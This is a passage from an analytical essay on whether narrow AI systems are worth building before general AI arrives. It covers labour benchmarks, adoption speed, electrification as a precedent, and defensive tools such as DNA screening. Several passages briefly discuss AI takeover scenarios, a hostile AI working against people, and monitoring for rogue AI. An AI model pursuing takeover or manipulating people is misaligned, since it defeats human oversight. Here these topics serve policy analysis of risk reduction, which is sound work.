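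However, the index leaves out much of what would make a worker "drop-in". Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and they made sure the brief and files contained everything the agent needed. A new employee rarely gets such complete instructions. An agent could pass every project and still be poor at finding out what a company wants. The index may also understate what AI can do in some areas, because it omits back-end programming, which was hard to judge on the evaluation website.

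Epoch AI, a research group, tested the missing part on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which the models had to gather context and use tools. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A follow-up in November included Fable 5.2. None of the six models in it met the standard that Epoch sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

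Computer use is the gap on Aschenbrenner's list that has narrowed most clearly. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on part of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Anthropic also reports that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days. The ability to learn a particular workplace seems to be taking longer to develop. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls the model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, which he says leaves out most actual jobs.

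The pattern of failures also makes one economy-wide jump less likely. On the Remote Labor Index, models don't do worse on projects that took people longer, although Aschenbrenner treated task length as a central obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but still could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. If this pattern continues, general AI's predecessors will overtake narrow systems one job at a time. The owner of any one system could still lose its market to a single release, as Aschenbrenner feared, but different owners' losses would be spread over years.

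### What the revenue figures show

Companies have already bought a great deal of AI, which suggests they can do more than a little with a model before the drop-in worker arrives. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported annualised revenue of about $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026. Williams, who is sceptical about superintelligence, describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history.

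These figures rule out the crudest version of the view, that models short of general AI earn almost nothing. Aschenbrenner made a weaker claim, that companies would not yet have "fully harnessed" such models, and he expected the economic value of AI to grow tenfold every year or two. If OpenAI kept growing at its recent pace, it would grow about elevenfold in two years. *AI 2027* also has sales growing quickly before general AI, with its fictional leading company reaching $35 billion in revenue in 2026.

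Revenue is weaker evidence of whether large, slow deployments pay off, which is the question that matters to an owner. It measures what customers pay AI companies, whether or not the customers gain from it. Much of it can also come from purchases that need little integration, such as a chatbot subscription that an employee can start using the same afternoon and the employer can cancel when something better appears. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument would still make such purchases. The figures would count against his argument only if they showed that companies were recovering the cost of projects that took years to install.

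Freelance hiring gives some support to the premise that current models take work to use. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients are evidently still paying people to do a lot of work alongside the models.

### Whether integration work carries over

The main objection to Aschenbrenner's argument is that a company doesn't start again with each model. Once it has organized its data, secured permission to use it, worked out how to check results and redesigned its workflow, the next model can use all of that. Part of the first deployment's value would then be in preparing for the next. Work that carries over this way increases upgrade capture, described in the previous section.

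In the worked example, the system lost $9.7 million on a cost of $30 million at a three-year median. It would break even if about 39 percent of that cost went on work the company would otherwise have to pay for again when general AI arrives.

The Remote Labor Index is a small example of which work stays useful as models improve. It has used the same projects, briefs and professional examples for every model since October 2025, and human evaluators still compare each agent's work with those examples. But the Center for AI Safety no longer builds its own tools for running the models, and instead uses slightly modified versions of the standard coding tools that their makers sell. It also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge, which it tuned to match their verdicts on four earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9 percent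 of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent for the human evaluators.

So the record of what good work looks like remained useful with newer models, but a check tuned to older models' mistakes did not. Similarly, a company's sample contracts with a lawyer's corrections will probably be useful to almost any later system, but a filter that catches one model's typical errors may miss the next one's.

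Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner can accept all of this and reply that a drop-in worker could do the reusable work cheaply, letting a rival that had waited catch up within weeks. If the work then cost a tenth of what it does today, even a company that had spent its entire $30 million on reusable work would save only $3 million when general AI arrived, which would not cover its loss.

That reply is strongest for work that consists of reading and organising a company's existing records, and weaker for decisions about access and liability. The Epoch results also suggest that current models still struggle to gather context for themselves. Until they improve, companies that have written down how their work is done have an advantage.

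## The view that adoption sets the pace whatever the date of general AI

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on general AI arriving soon and being quick to install. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that general AI would spread slowly however capable it was. They call AI a "normal" technology in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because people and organisations change slowly. If they are right, the owner of a narrow system can learn more about how long it has before general AI replaces it from the people who use it than from any forecast of when general AI will arrive.

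### Where the time goes

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product. *Diffusion* includes the changes to organisations, laws and norms that let a product bring widespread benefits.

The slow stages determine when most of the value appears. In a hypothetical example, a method takes one year to develop, two more to become a product, three to find serious users and ten to change how an industry works. Doubling the speed of invention would save six months out of 16 years.

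In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists what limits the speed of each stage. Herding slows invention, as researchers crowd into popular ideas and neglect others that might lead to a breakthrough.

Product developers face a gap between capability and reliability, because a model that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Test scores can hide this gap. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and covers little of the rest of a lawyer's job. Companies also keep much of the information a product would need as trade secrets, or never write it down.

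Developers may therefore have to learn from how a product is used in order to improve it, so slow adoption can slow invention too. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took decades because developers had to test each version on real roads.

Users then need time to learn. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select them automatically, which shows that a better product can quickly remove this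 kind of barrier.

Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold a narrow AI tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next system for longer, whether it is narrow or general.

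Laws and institutions can take the longest to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

### The example of electric factories

The main historical example for this view is the electrification of factories. In the steam age, a central engine drove all the machines in a factory through rotating shafts and belts. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. They saved a little on fuel and gained slightly better control, according to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019), but otherwise worked as before.

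The larger gains came from putting a separate motor in every machine. Shafts lost energy to friction over distance, so engineers had packed machines close to the power source. Without shafts, they could arrange a factory around the movement of workers and goods. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the shift to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that electricity let industry produce more from the same capital and labour. The economist Chad Syverson pointed out, in a talk covered in Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), that at least half of American factories had no electric power until 1919, three decades after the first working alternating-current motor.

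A mill owner who fitted one large motor in 1900 was in a similar position to the buyer of a narrow AI system today. The motor did the old job slightly better, and a much better arrangement was coming. But the motor could still save fuel for years, because rebuilding the mill for the new arrangement was expensive.

The comparison with electrification has weaknesses. Replacing software doesn't usually require a new building. Also, new factories made the most of electricity, so an old mill could have lost its customers to one of them without changing anything itself. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but would give equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology, which faded early. Electrification shows that a long delay is possible,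 but not how long the delay will be for AI.

### Why announcing general AI would close no window

In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had clearly worked and had immediate consequences when it was used. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They write that a company's declaration that it has built AGI "is not an actionable event" and gives businesses no reason to change their plans.

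They argue that what a system achieves depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. An AI might know enough to outperform a medical researcher, but it could not do the researcher's job unless society let it run large experiments on people. They think similar obstacles exist in virtually every job. Useful products could therefore reach different industries at very different times, even if those products all used the same model.

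For a narrow system, the window would then close when someone installs a better product for the same job, which could be long after the arrival date. The table applies this to the system in the worked example, with a two-year lag and ten years of use. Values are in millions of dollars, with no residual share.

| Time from general AI's arrival to displacement | Median arrival 3 years away | Median arrival 10 years away | Median arrival 25 years away |
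|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10.9 | +16.0 | +29.5 |
| 5 years | +19.0 | +32.2 | +37.3 |
| 10 years | +38.9 | +40.5 | +40.9 |
| 12 years or more | +41.2 | +41.2 | +41.2 |

If general AI displaces the narrow system as soon as it arrives, the difference in value between a 3-year and a 25-year median timeline is $40.4 million. With a ten-year delay, the difference falls to $2 million. With a delay of 12 years or more, the timeline makes no difference, because the owner would retire the system before general AI could replace it, even if general AI arrived tomorrow.

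However, the barriers that protect an installed system also delay a new one. If they lengthened the deployment lag from two years to eight, the system's value would fall from $41.2 million to $22.8 million, even if general AI never displaced it. The view therefore favours narrow systems that people already use over those that still need approval. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses not to rush into half-finished AI products and to experiment carefully before automating important processes.

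An announcement of AGI could also lead buyers who believe it to postpone their purchases, as in Balcer and Lippman's model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI. A company selling narrow software could lose orders after such a declaration, even if it were false.

### The exception for AI that improves itself

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, the loop in *AI 2027* in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, could undermine their view. In 2025 they mostly played it down. They argued in their guide that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

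By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but still maintained that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this account, self-improving AI could abruptly change the pace of invention without changing the pace of adoption as much.

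The evidence is mixed on how close the exception is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The acceleration METR found, described in the previous section, was in benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether AI is improving as quickly at open-ended work.

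The same November 2026 essay announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated the central claim that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities do. It also put more emphasis on removing those limits. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation. If reforms like these succeed, new systems will reach users sooner, and the systems they replace will have shorter windows of use.

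The view that even the most capable models will have slow effects is hard to test by watching the models. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They were more specific in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague from *AI 2027*. They said that "strong AGI" would have to develop through use in the real world rather than in a lab alone. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

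That concession narrows the claim that the date doesn't matter. The claim is safest for the kind of AGI that a company might announce after good test results. An owner who thinks strong AGI could be in use by the early 2030s cannot rely on the bottom rows of the table.

### Erdil's route to a similar answer

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend an essay by the researcher Ege Erdil, who argues that transformative AI capabilities are themselves several decades away. Erdil thinks better software alone will not be enough, because AI that can do most work needs far more computing power and data, which take time to build up. Automated researchers would face the same shortage, Erdil argues, since they would still need computing power to test their ideas.

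Both arguments imply a long window, so both support narrow projects that pay back slowly. But Erdil's argument moves the owner to the right in the table, while Narayanan and Kapoor's moves the owner down. In Erdil's argument, the owner gains because general AI is unlikely to arrive while the system is in use. If that forecast is wrong and general AI comes in three years, his argument about computing power and data gives no reason to expect a delay before it displaces the system. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the owner could still use the system during the years it takes for general AI to be adopted.

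Different evidence would also weaken the two arguments. Rapid progress on hard tasks would weaken Erdil's, while fast adoption, such as a hospital replacing its software in a month, would do more to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Does general AI need real-world practice?

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned Narayanan about the limits on AI progress in the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). They began with the idea that an AI agent for booking travel has to learn from its failures in real use. This takes time, and few customers want to be test subjects, so companies build narrower products and write extra code for unusual cases. Narayanan expected AI to learn to handle such cases eventually, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations.

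Cotra suggested that general AI might avoid most of this. Developers could train it on games, code and simulations, where it can practice easily, and what it learned might transfer to other work. After ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Real-world testing would then hold back narrow systems much more than general ones, because each narrow system would need a lot of experience of its own.

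Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count against the speed limit, but added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the supply of data. A reader can catch a mistake in a research report written by an AI, but an AI that shops for its user may have already spent the money by the time the user notices a mistake.

Several observations would change Narayanan's mind:

- Developers produce a real-world skill entirely or mostly in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
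- A small team builds an agent that shops reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general assistant that can send emails and book flights works well without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies start letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money internally.

Cotra did not give an equally specific list, but named transfer from cheap training to messy work as one observation that would separate the two views. Poor transfer would count against Cotra's position, as would evidence that developers need vast amounts of data for each job. Cotra said a need for that much data would be much better for safety. Cotra also wanted AI companies to disclose more about how they use their own systems, since outsiders could otherwise miss a sudden change.

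The test results in the previous section only partly answer this view. Each Remote Labor Index project ends with a file that evaluators inspect, so a mistake doesn't harm the client. Neither the index nor Epoch AI's tests measure how much real-world practice a model would need before a company could let it act unsupervised.

Cotra and Narayanan also had different events in mind, so both can be right. Narayanan was describing how long AI would take to change the whole economy, which depends on cautious fields such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive effects could appear, especially harmful ones, since people who misuse AI don't wait for regulators. The owner of a narrow AI system needs to know when general AI will reach that system's market, which could be around the time of the first explosive effects or closer to when the whole economy has changed.

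### Could general AI do the work of adoption?

People had to fit every earlier technology into their work. General AI, by definition, could do nearly all the cognitive work of fitting itself in. It could read a company's records, interview the staff, connect the databases, test the new process and write the training manual. Newman raises this objection in *Lab vs. Life*, suggesting that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. If so, electrification is a poor guide to how quickly general AI would be adopted, because people had to redesign factories to use electric motors.

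Newman adds that a few fast adopters may be enough. A start-up or a lightly regulated country could use general AI first and take business from slower rivals, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. The owner of a narrow system could then lose its customers even if the established firms in its industry never changed their software. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with slow diffusion.

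People who expect fast adoption often cite surveys of how many professionals already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these surveys group very different uses together. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. These figures are too old to show how doctors use current models, but they do show that high overall adoption can include little use for important work such as diagnosis.

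Their broader reply is that the slowest parts of adoption are not cognitive work. A better model can draft an application to a regulator in an afternoon, but the regulator still has to approve it. Patients in a clinical trial need time to respond to a drug. A hospital misled by one system may want a year of results before it trusts another, and someone has to accept liability if the new one fails.

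The objection is convincing for product development and staff training, which consist largely of reading, writing and explaining, but much weaker where adoption waits for a legal decision, a physical process or a record of safe use. An ordinary office tool for preparing accounts could therefore have a short window even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy as a whole. Doctronic's chatbot has more protection because of its agreement with Utah.

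Even that protection depends on choices that people could reverse. Newman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor are partly recommending that societies keep people in control of AI and not let developers experiment freely on the public. A state that found general AI safe and cheap could decide to approve it quickly. A company that counts on ten years of income from a licensed narrow system therefore also depends on what legislators decide.

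## The view that some narrow tools should come first to make general AI safer

A narrow system that general AI replaces after a year is usually a bad investment for its owner, but it could still be worth building if people badly needed it during that year. Several researchers and funders therefore want certain narrow AI tools in use before general AI arrives for their value during the transition, even though some may never pay for themselves.

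### Differential development and d/acc

Philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Wikipedia's *Differential technological development*. The idea is to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that people have protective ones in time to deal with harmful ones.

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies, such as virus scanners, protect against harm from another technology. Safety technologies, such as car brakes, make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal power, do the same job at lower risk. The paper also allows for delaying the risky technology. Both approaches require people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when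 it arrives, and Sandbrink concludes that both are sometimes possible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, favours a version of this view called d/acc. In his *d/acc* (2025), the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers in physical security, biology, computer security and information. He also wants defences that don't give more power to a central authority, which could itself become the danger, so air filters suit his approach better than mass surveillance does.

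Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) includes a rough calculation for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, quickly warning infected people by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes the measures don't overlap.

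### Tools for judgement, coordination and specific risks

Unlike air filters, many of the tools that could serve the same purpose are AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identify three promising groups of these tools.

The first group of tools helps people judge what is true and what is likely to happen. It includes AI forecasters, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical forecasting tool that is as easy to use as a search engine and gives answers as good as those of the best human forecasters. A minister could ask it how likely a new model is to cause a serious cyberattack, then compare the odds under two policies.

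Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. Two laboratories might both prefer to develop AI more slowly, but neither will do so if it can't check on the other. An AI inspector could examine each laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had kept its promise to slow down. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* points out that a sufficiently secure AI intermediary would let people negotiate using information that is now too sensitive to share.

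The remaining tools each deal with a specific danger. They include AI that does safety research, AI that protects computer systems from theft and intrusion, and AI that screens for pandemic pathogens.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to speed up tools like these:

- **Data and tests.** Developers need examples of good work and a way to score results. For a tool that catches bad decisions, someone could start by collecting known errors.
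- **Scaffolding.** This is software built around a general model to make it better at one job.
- **Computing power.** As AI takes over more research, progress on a tool will depend on how much computing power companies and governments give it.
- **Barriers outside AI.** A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or an institution that is ready to use it.

One group can do much of the work of speeding up helpful tools without anyone else's agreement. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives this as a main reason to choose that approach over slowing down harmful tools. A useful tool needs only one successful developer. If one developer drops a profitable but dangerous product, however, another can build it.

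### Why a lead of months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades, and they think the gain might be only weeks or months for products with obvious commercial value. But when AI is improving quickly, models a few months apart can have very different abilities. A small speed-up could therefore bring a protective capability into use before the threat it addresses, instead of after it.

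On this view, even scaffolding that the next model will make useless can be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces something that lasts, such as data for training a better tool.

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new AI model makes it much easier to design dangerous sequences that current software misses, and that an improved screening tool would catch most of them. Two years later, general AI provides far better screening, which makes the tool obsolete. During those two years, the chance of a successful attack is 0.5 percent a month without the tool and 0.1 percent a month with it.

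| When the tool is ready | Time to adopt it | Months without protection | Chance of an attack over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 24 | 11.3% |
| 6 months before the threat | none | 0 | 2.4% |
| 6 months after the threat | none | 6 | 4.7% |
| 6 months before the threat | 11 months | 5 | 4.3% |
| 6 months after the threat | 11 months | 17 | 8.8% |

Having the tool ready six months before the threat rather than six months after roughly halves the risk, whichever adoption time applies. The tool is worth having in every case, even though it lasts at most two years.

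The value of finishing the tool 12 months earlier depends on how long companies take to adopt it. If they can install it at once, only six of those months count, because the tool is in use six months before the threat arrives, and finishing a tool sooner adds nothing once it will be in use by then. If adoption takes 11 months, all 12 months count. Even so, the earlier tool comes into use five months after the threat arrives, and its backers could close that gap just as well by cutting the adoption time to six months.

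The figure of 11 months comes from a policy the United States published on 5 November 2026. The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. Screening had been voluntary, and the government will phase in the requirement over 340 days, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a report in China Science Daily.

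Even with full compliance, the policy wouldn't cover buyers without federal money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls on Congress to include them. Wang also reports concern about DNA-making machines already in laboratories, since the policy applies only to new ones. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio set a target of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

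Screening software has improved faster than the rules on screening. Horvitz (2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*) tested four screening tools whose makers had recently updated them to recognise AI-altered sequences. Two exceeded the standard in the US screening framework, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still considers new approaches urgent because AI design methods keep changing. For now, an extra month of work may reduce the risk more if it goes towards getting suppliers to screen than towards improving the software.

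### Whether short timelines make the tools more valuable

People who expect general AI soon often treat these tools as especially urgent. Whether that makes the tools more valuable depends on what the work changes. The transition value of working on a tool is roughly:

T = (p₁ − p₀) × r × v − s

Here p₁ is the chance that the tool is in use in time if someone does the work, and p₀ is the chance if no one does. The variable r is how much having the tool in time reduces the chance of disaster, v is the value of the future if people avoid disaster, and s is any harm the work itself causes, in the same units as v.

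Short timelines reduce p₁ because general AI is more likely to arrive first, but they can increase the difference between p₁ and p₀. The table gives that difference in percentage points for a constant hazard rate, with general AI's arrival as the deadline. The times in the table include adoption.

| Work | Median arrival 3 years away | Median arrival 10 years away | Median arrival 25 years away |
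|---|---|---|---|
| Build a one-year tool that nobody else would build | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Build a six-year tool that nobody else would build | 25 | 66 | 85 |
| Finish a tool in one year instead of two | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Finish a tool in six years instead of seven | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Short timelines raise the value of speeding up a tool that someone would build anyway. If the median estimate for general AI is three years away, finishing the tool in one year instead of two adds 16 percentage points to the chance that it arrives in time. With a ten-year median, the gain is only six points, because the tool would probably have arrived in time anyway. Short timelines lower the value of a tool that nobody else would build, unless they also make the tool more useful. A tool that takes six years to build would have to reduce risk about 2.6 times as much with a three-year median as with a ten-year one to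 be worth the same.

A team also gets fewer attempts when time is short, so its choice of tools matters more. If it brings one tool a year into use, it can expect to complete about four before general AI if the median arrival time is three years, and about 14 if the median is ten years.

Buterin considers short timelines the most compelling objection to his first essay on d/acc. People could build all the defences he wants if they had 50 years, but they might not if general AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later. He proposes holding AI developers and users liable for harm and, if that isn't enough, having the ability to restrict computing power for a year or two to give people more time to build defences.

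In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin says that his case is stronger if timelines are longer. He adds that the scenario gives its leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that longer timelines leave more time for defensive technology, but doubts that defenders could keep up on short ones. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months, so the trustworthy AIs would tend to be behind. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months may matter little, because both a takeover and a defence would depend on physical infrastructure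 that takes years to build.

Kokotajlo raises a further problem for tools meant to protect people from manipulation by AI. In his scenario, nobody can build them until 2028, when a hostile AI may already be working against anyone who tries. If so, spending more money earlier would not help much, because the tools would become possible only when the threat appeared.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about the period just before that point. His *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can improve safety a great deal but cannot yet disempower humanity. During that time, people could use AI to harden computer systems, watch for rogue AI and do safety research. Better safety would let them use more capable AI without losing control, which would improve safety further. This "safety feedback loop", as Carlsmith calls it, has to outpace or restrain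 a second loop, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

Carlsmith isn't sure whether people will get to use the sweet spot, or for how long. He also notes that it could differ between jobs. AI may be able to help people negotiate before it can do alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If general AI arrives soon, that would favour tools that today's models can already support.

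### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The value of the future, v, may also depend on the timeline. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the note, "leverage" means how much good a given effort is expected to do if a particular scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

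In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably develops transformative AI, progress afterwards is very fast, and governments have done little to prepare. By 2035, society has had nearly a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

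In their note, Mia and Will each estimated the chance of a "near-best future" if humanity avoids an AI takeover. They did this by multiplying four estimated probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
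| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No serious failure to reflect or to reconcile different values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Result given in the note | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Dividing the 2035 result by the 2027 result gives 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will, so the note estimates that the future is 30 to 50 percent more valuable on the medium timeline than on the short one. In the note, the short timeline does worse than the medium one mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the long timeline does worse mainly because authoritarian governments are expected to have more influence.

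Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now would plausibly pass that threshold. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The money and people available for this work have grown by roughly 10 to 25 percent a year, and nine more years at that pace would multiply them by 2.4 to 7.5.

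Detailed plans that use existing techniques suit short timelines, while recruiting students, supporting junior politicians and building up AI safety research in China suit longer ones. The note tentatively suggests that work to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, including better public reasoning, suits timelines of ten years or more, since humanity is then more likely to survive to benefit. Forecasting and fact-checking tools could therefore be worth most on long timelines, and tools for alignment research or computer security on short or medium ones. The division isn't strict, because a good forecasting tool might also help prevent a takeover.

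The paper acknowledges that its numbers are rough. It calls several of them "illegible guesses" and says that estimates made on a different day could have put the short timeline ahead. It presents its main lesson as conceptual: people should count the value of what they save as well as the risk they remove.

The figures support that caution. Mia's result for 2035 is four times Will's, mostly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. The 2045 column also seems to contain a mistake. Mia's four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 listed, which would make the 2035 future 75 percent more valuable than the 2045 one, not 93 percent.

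Even taken at face value, a 30 to 50 percent difference is smaller than some of the effects of timing. Finishing a tool in one year instead of two was worth about 2.6 times as much at a three-year median as at a ten-year median, and adjusting for this difference would still leave it worth more at the three-year median. A tool that takes six years to build and that nobody else would build was already worth more on the longer timeline, and the adjustment widens that gap.

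### Would the market build the tools anyway?

If companies would build a tool just as soon without help, p₁ and p₀ are equal and the extra work has no transition value. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for people choosing careers, accepts that this is true of some tools. Traders will pay for AI that forecasts prices, for example. There is less money in forecasting the effects of a treaty or in reasoning about ethics, so 80,000 Hours advises people to look for gaps like these.

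80,000 Hours also warns that the market may produce such tools too late. The technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 was proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived almost a year into the pandemic. A company that waits for general AI to make a verification tool cheap might finish the tool after the agreement it was meant to support has become impossible.

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the market's record. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example supports the claim that markets leave gaps, but it also suggests that people who worry about those gaps often fail to fill them.

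Paying for protection is part of the difficulty. A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the screening, but most of the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that the industry supports legal requirements, which would make competitors pay for screening too. She also expects that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. For tools without such customers, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a tool that meets a set standard.

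The market or a better model may soon overtake whatever a small group builds. Forethought concedes in its appendices that most speed-ups won't last, and recommends either quick projects or lasting inputs such as good datasets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also advise leaving some work until AI can do it cheaply, but in March 2025 they still thought that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on these tools. 80,000 Hours more cautiously suggests a few hundred people, because nobody yet knows which projects will help.

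### Could the tools bring general AI sooner?

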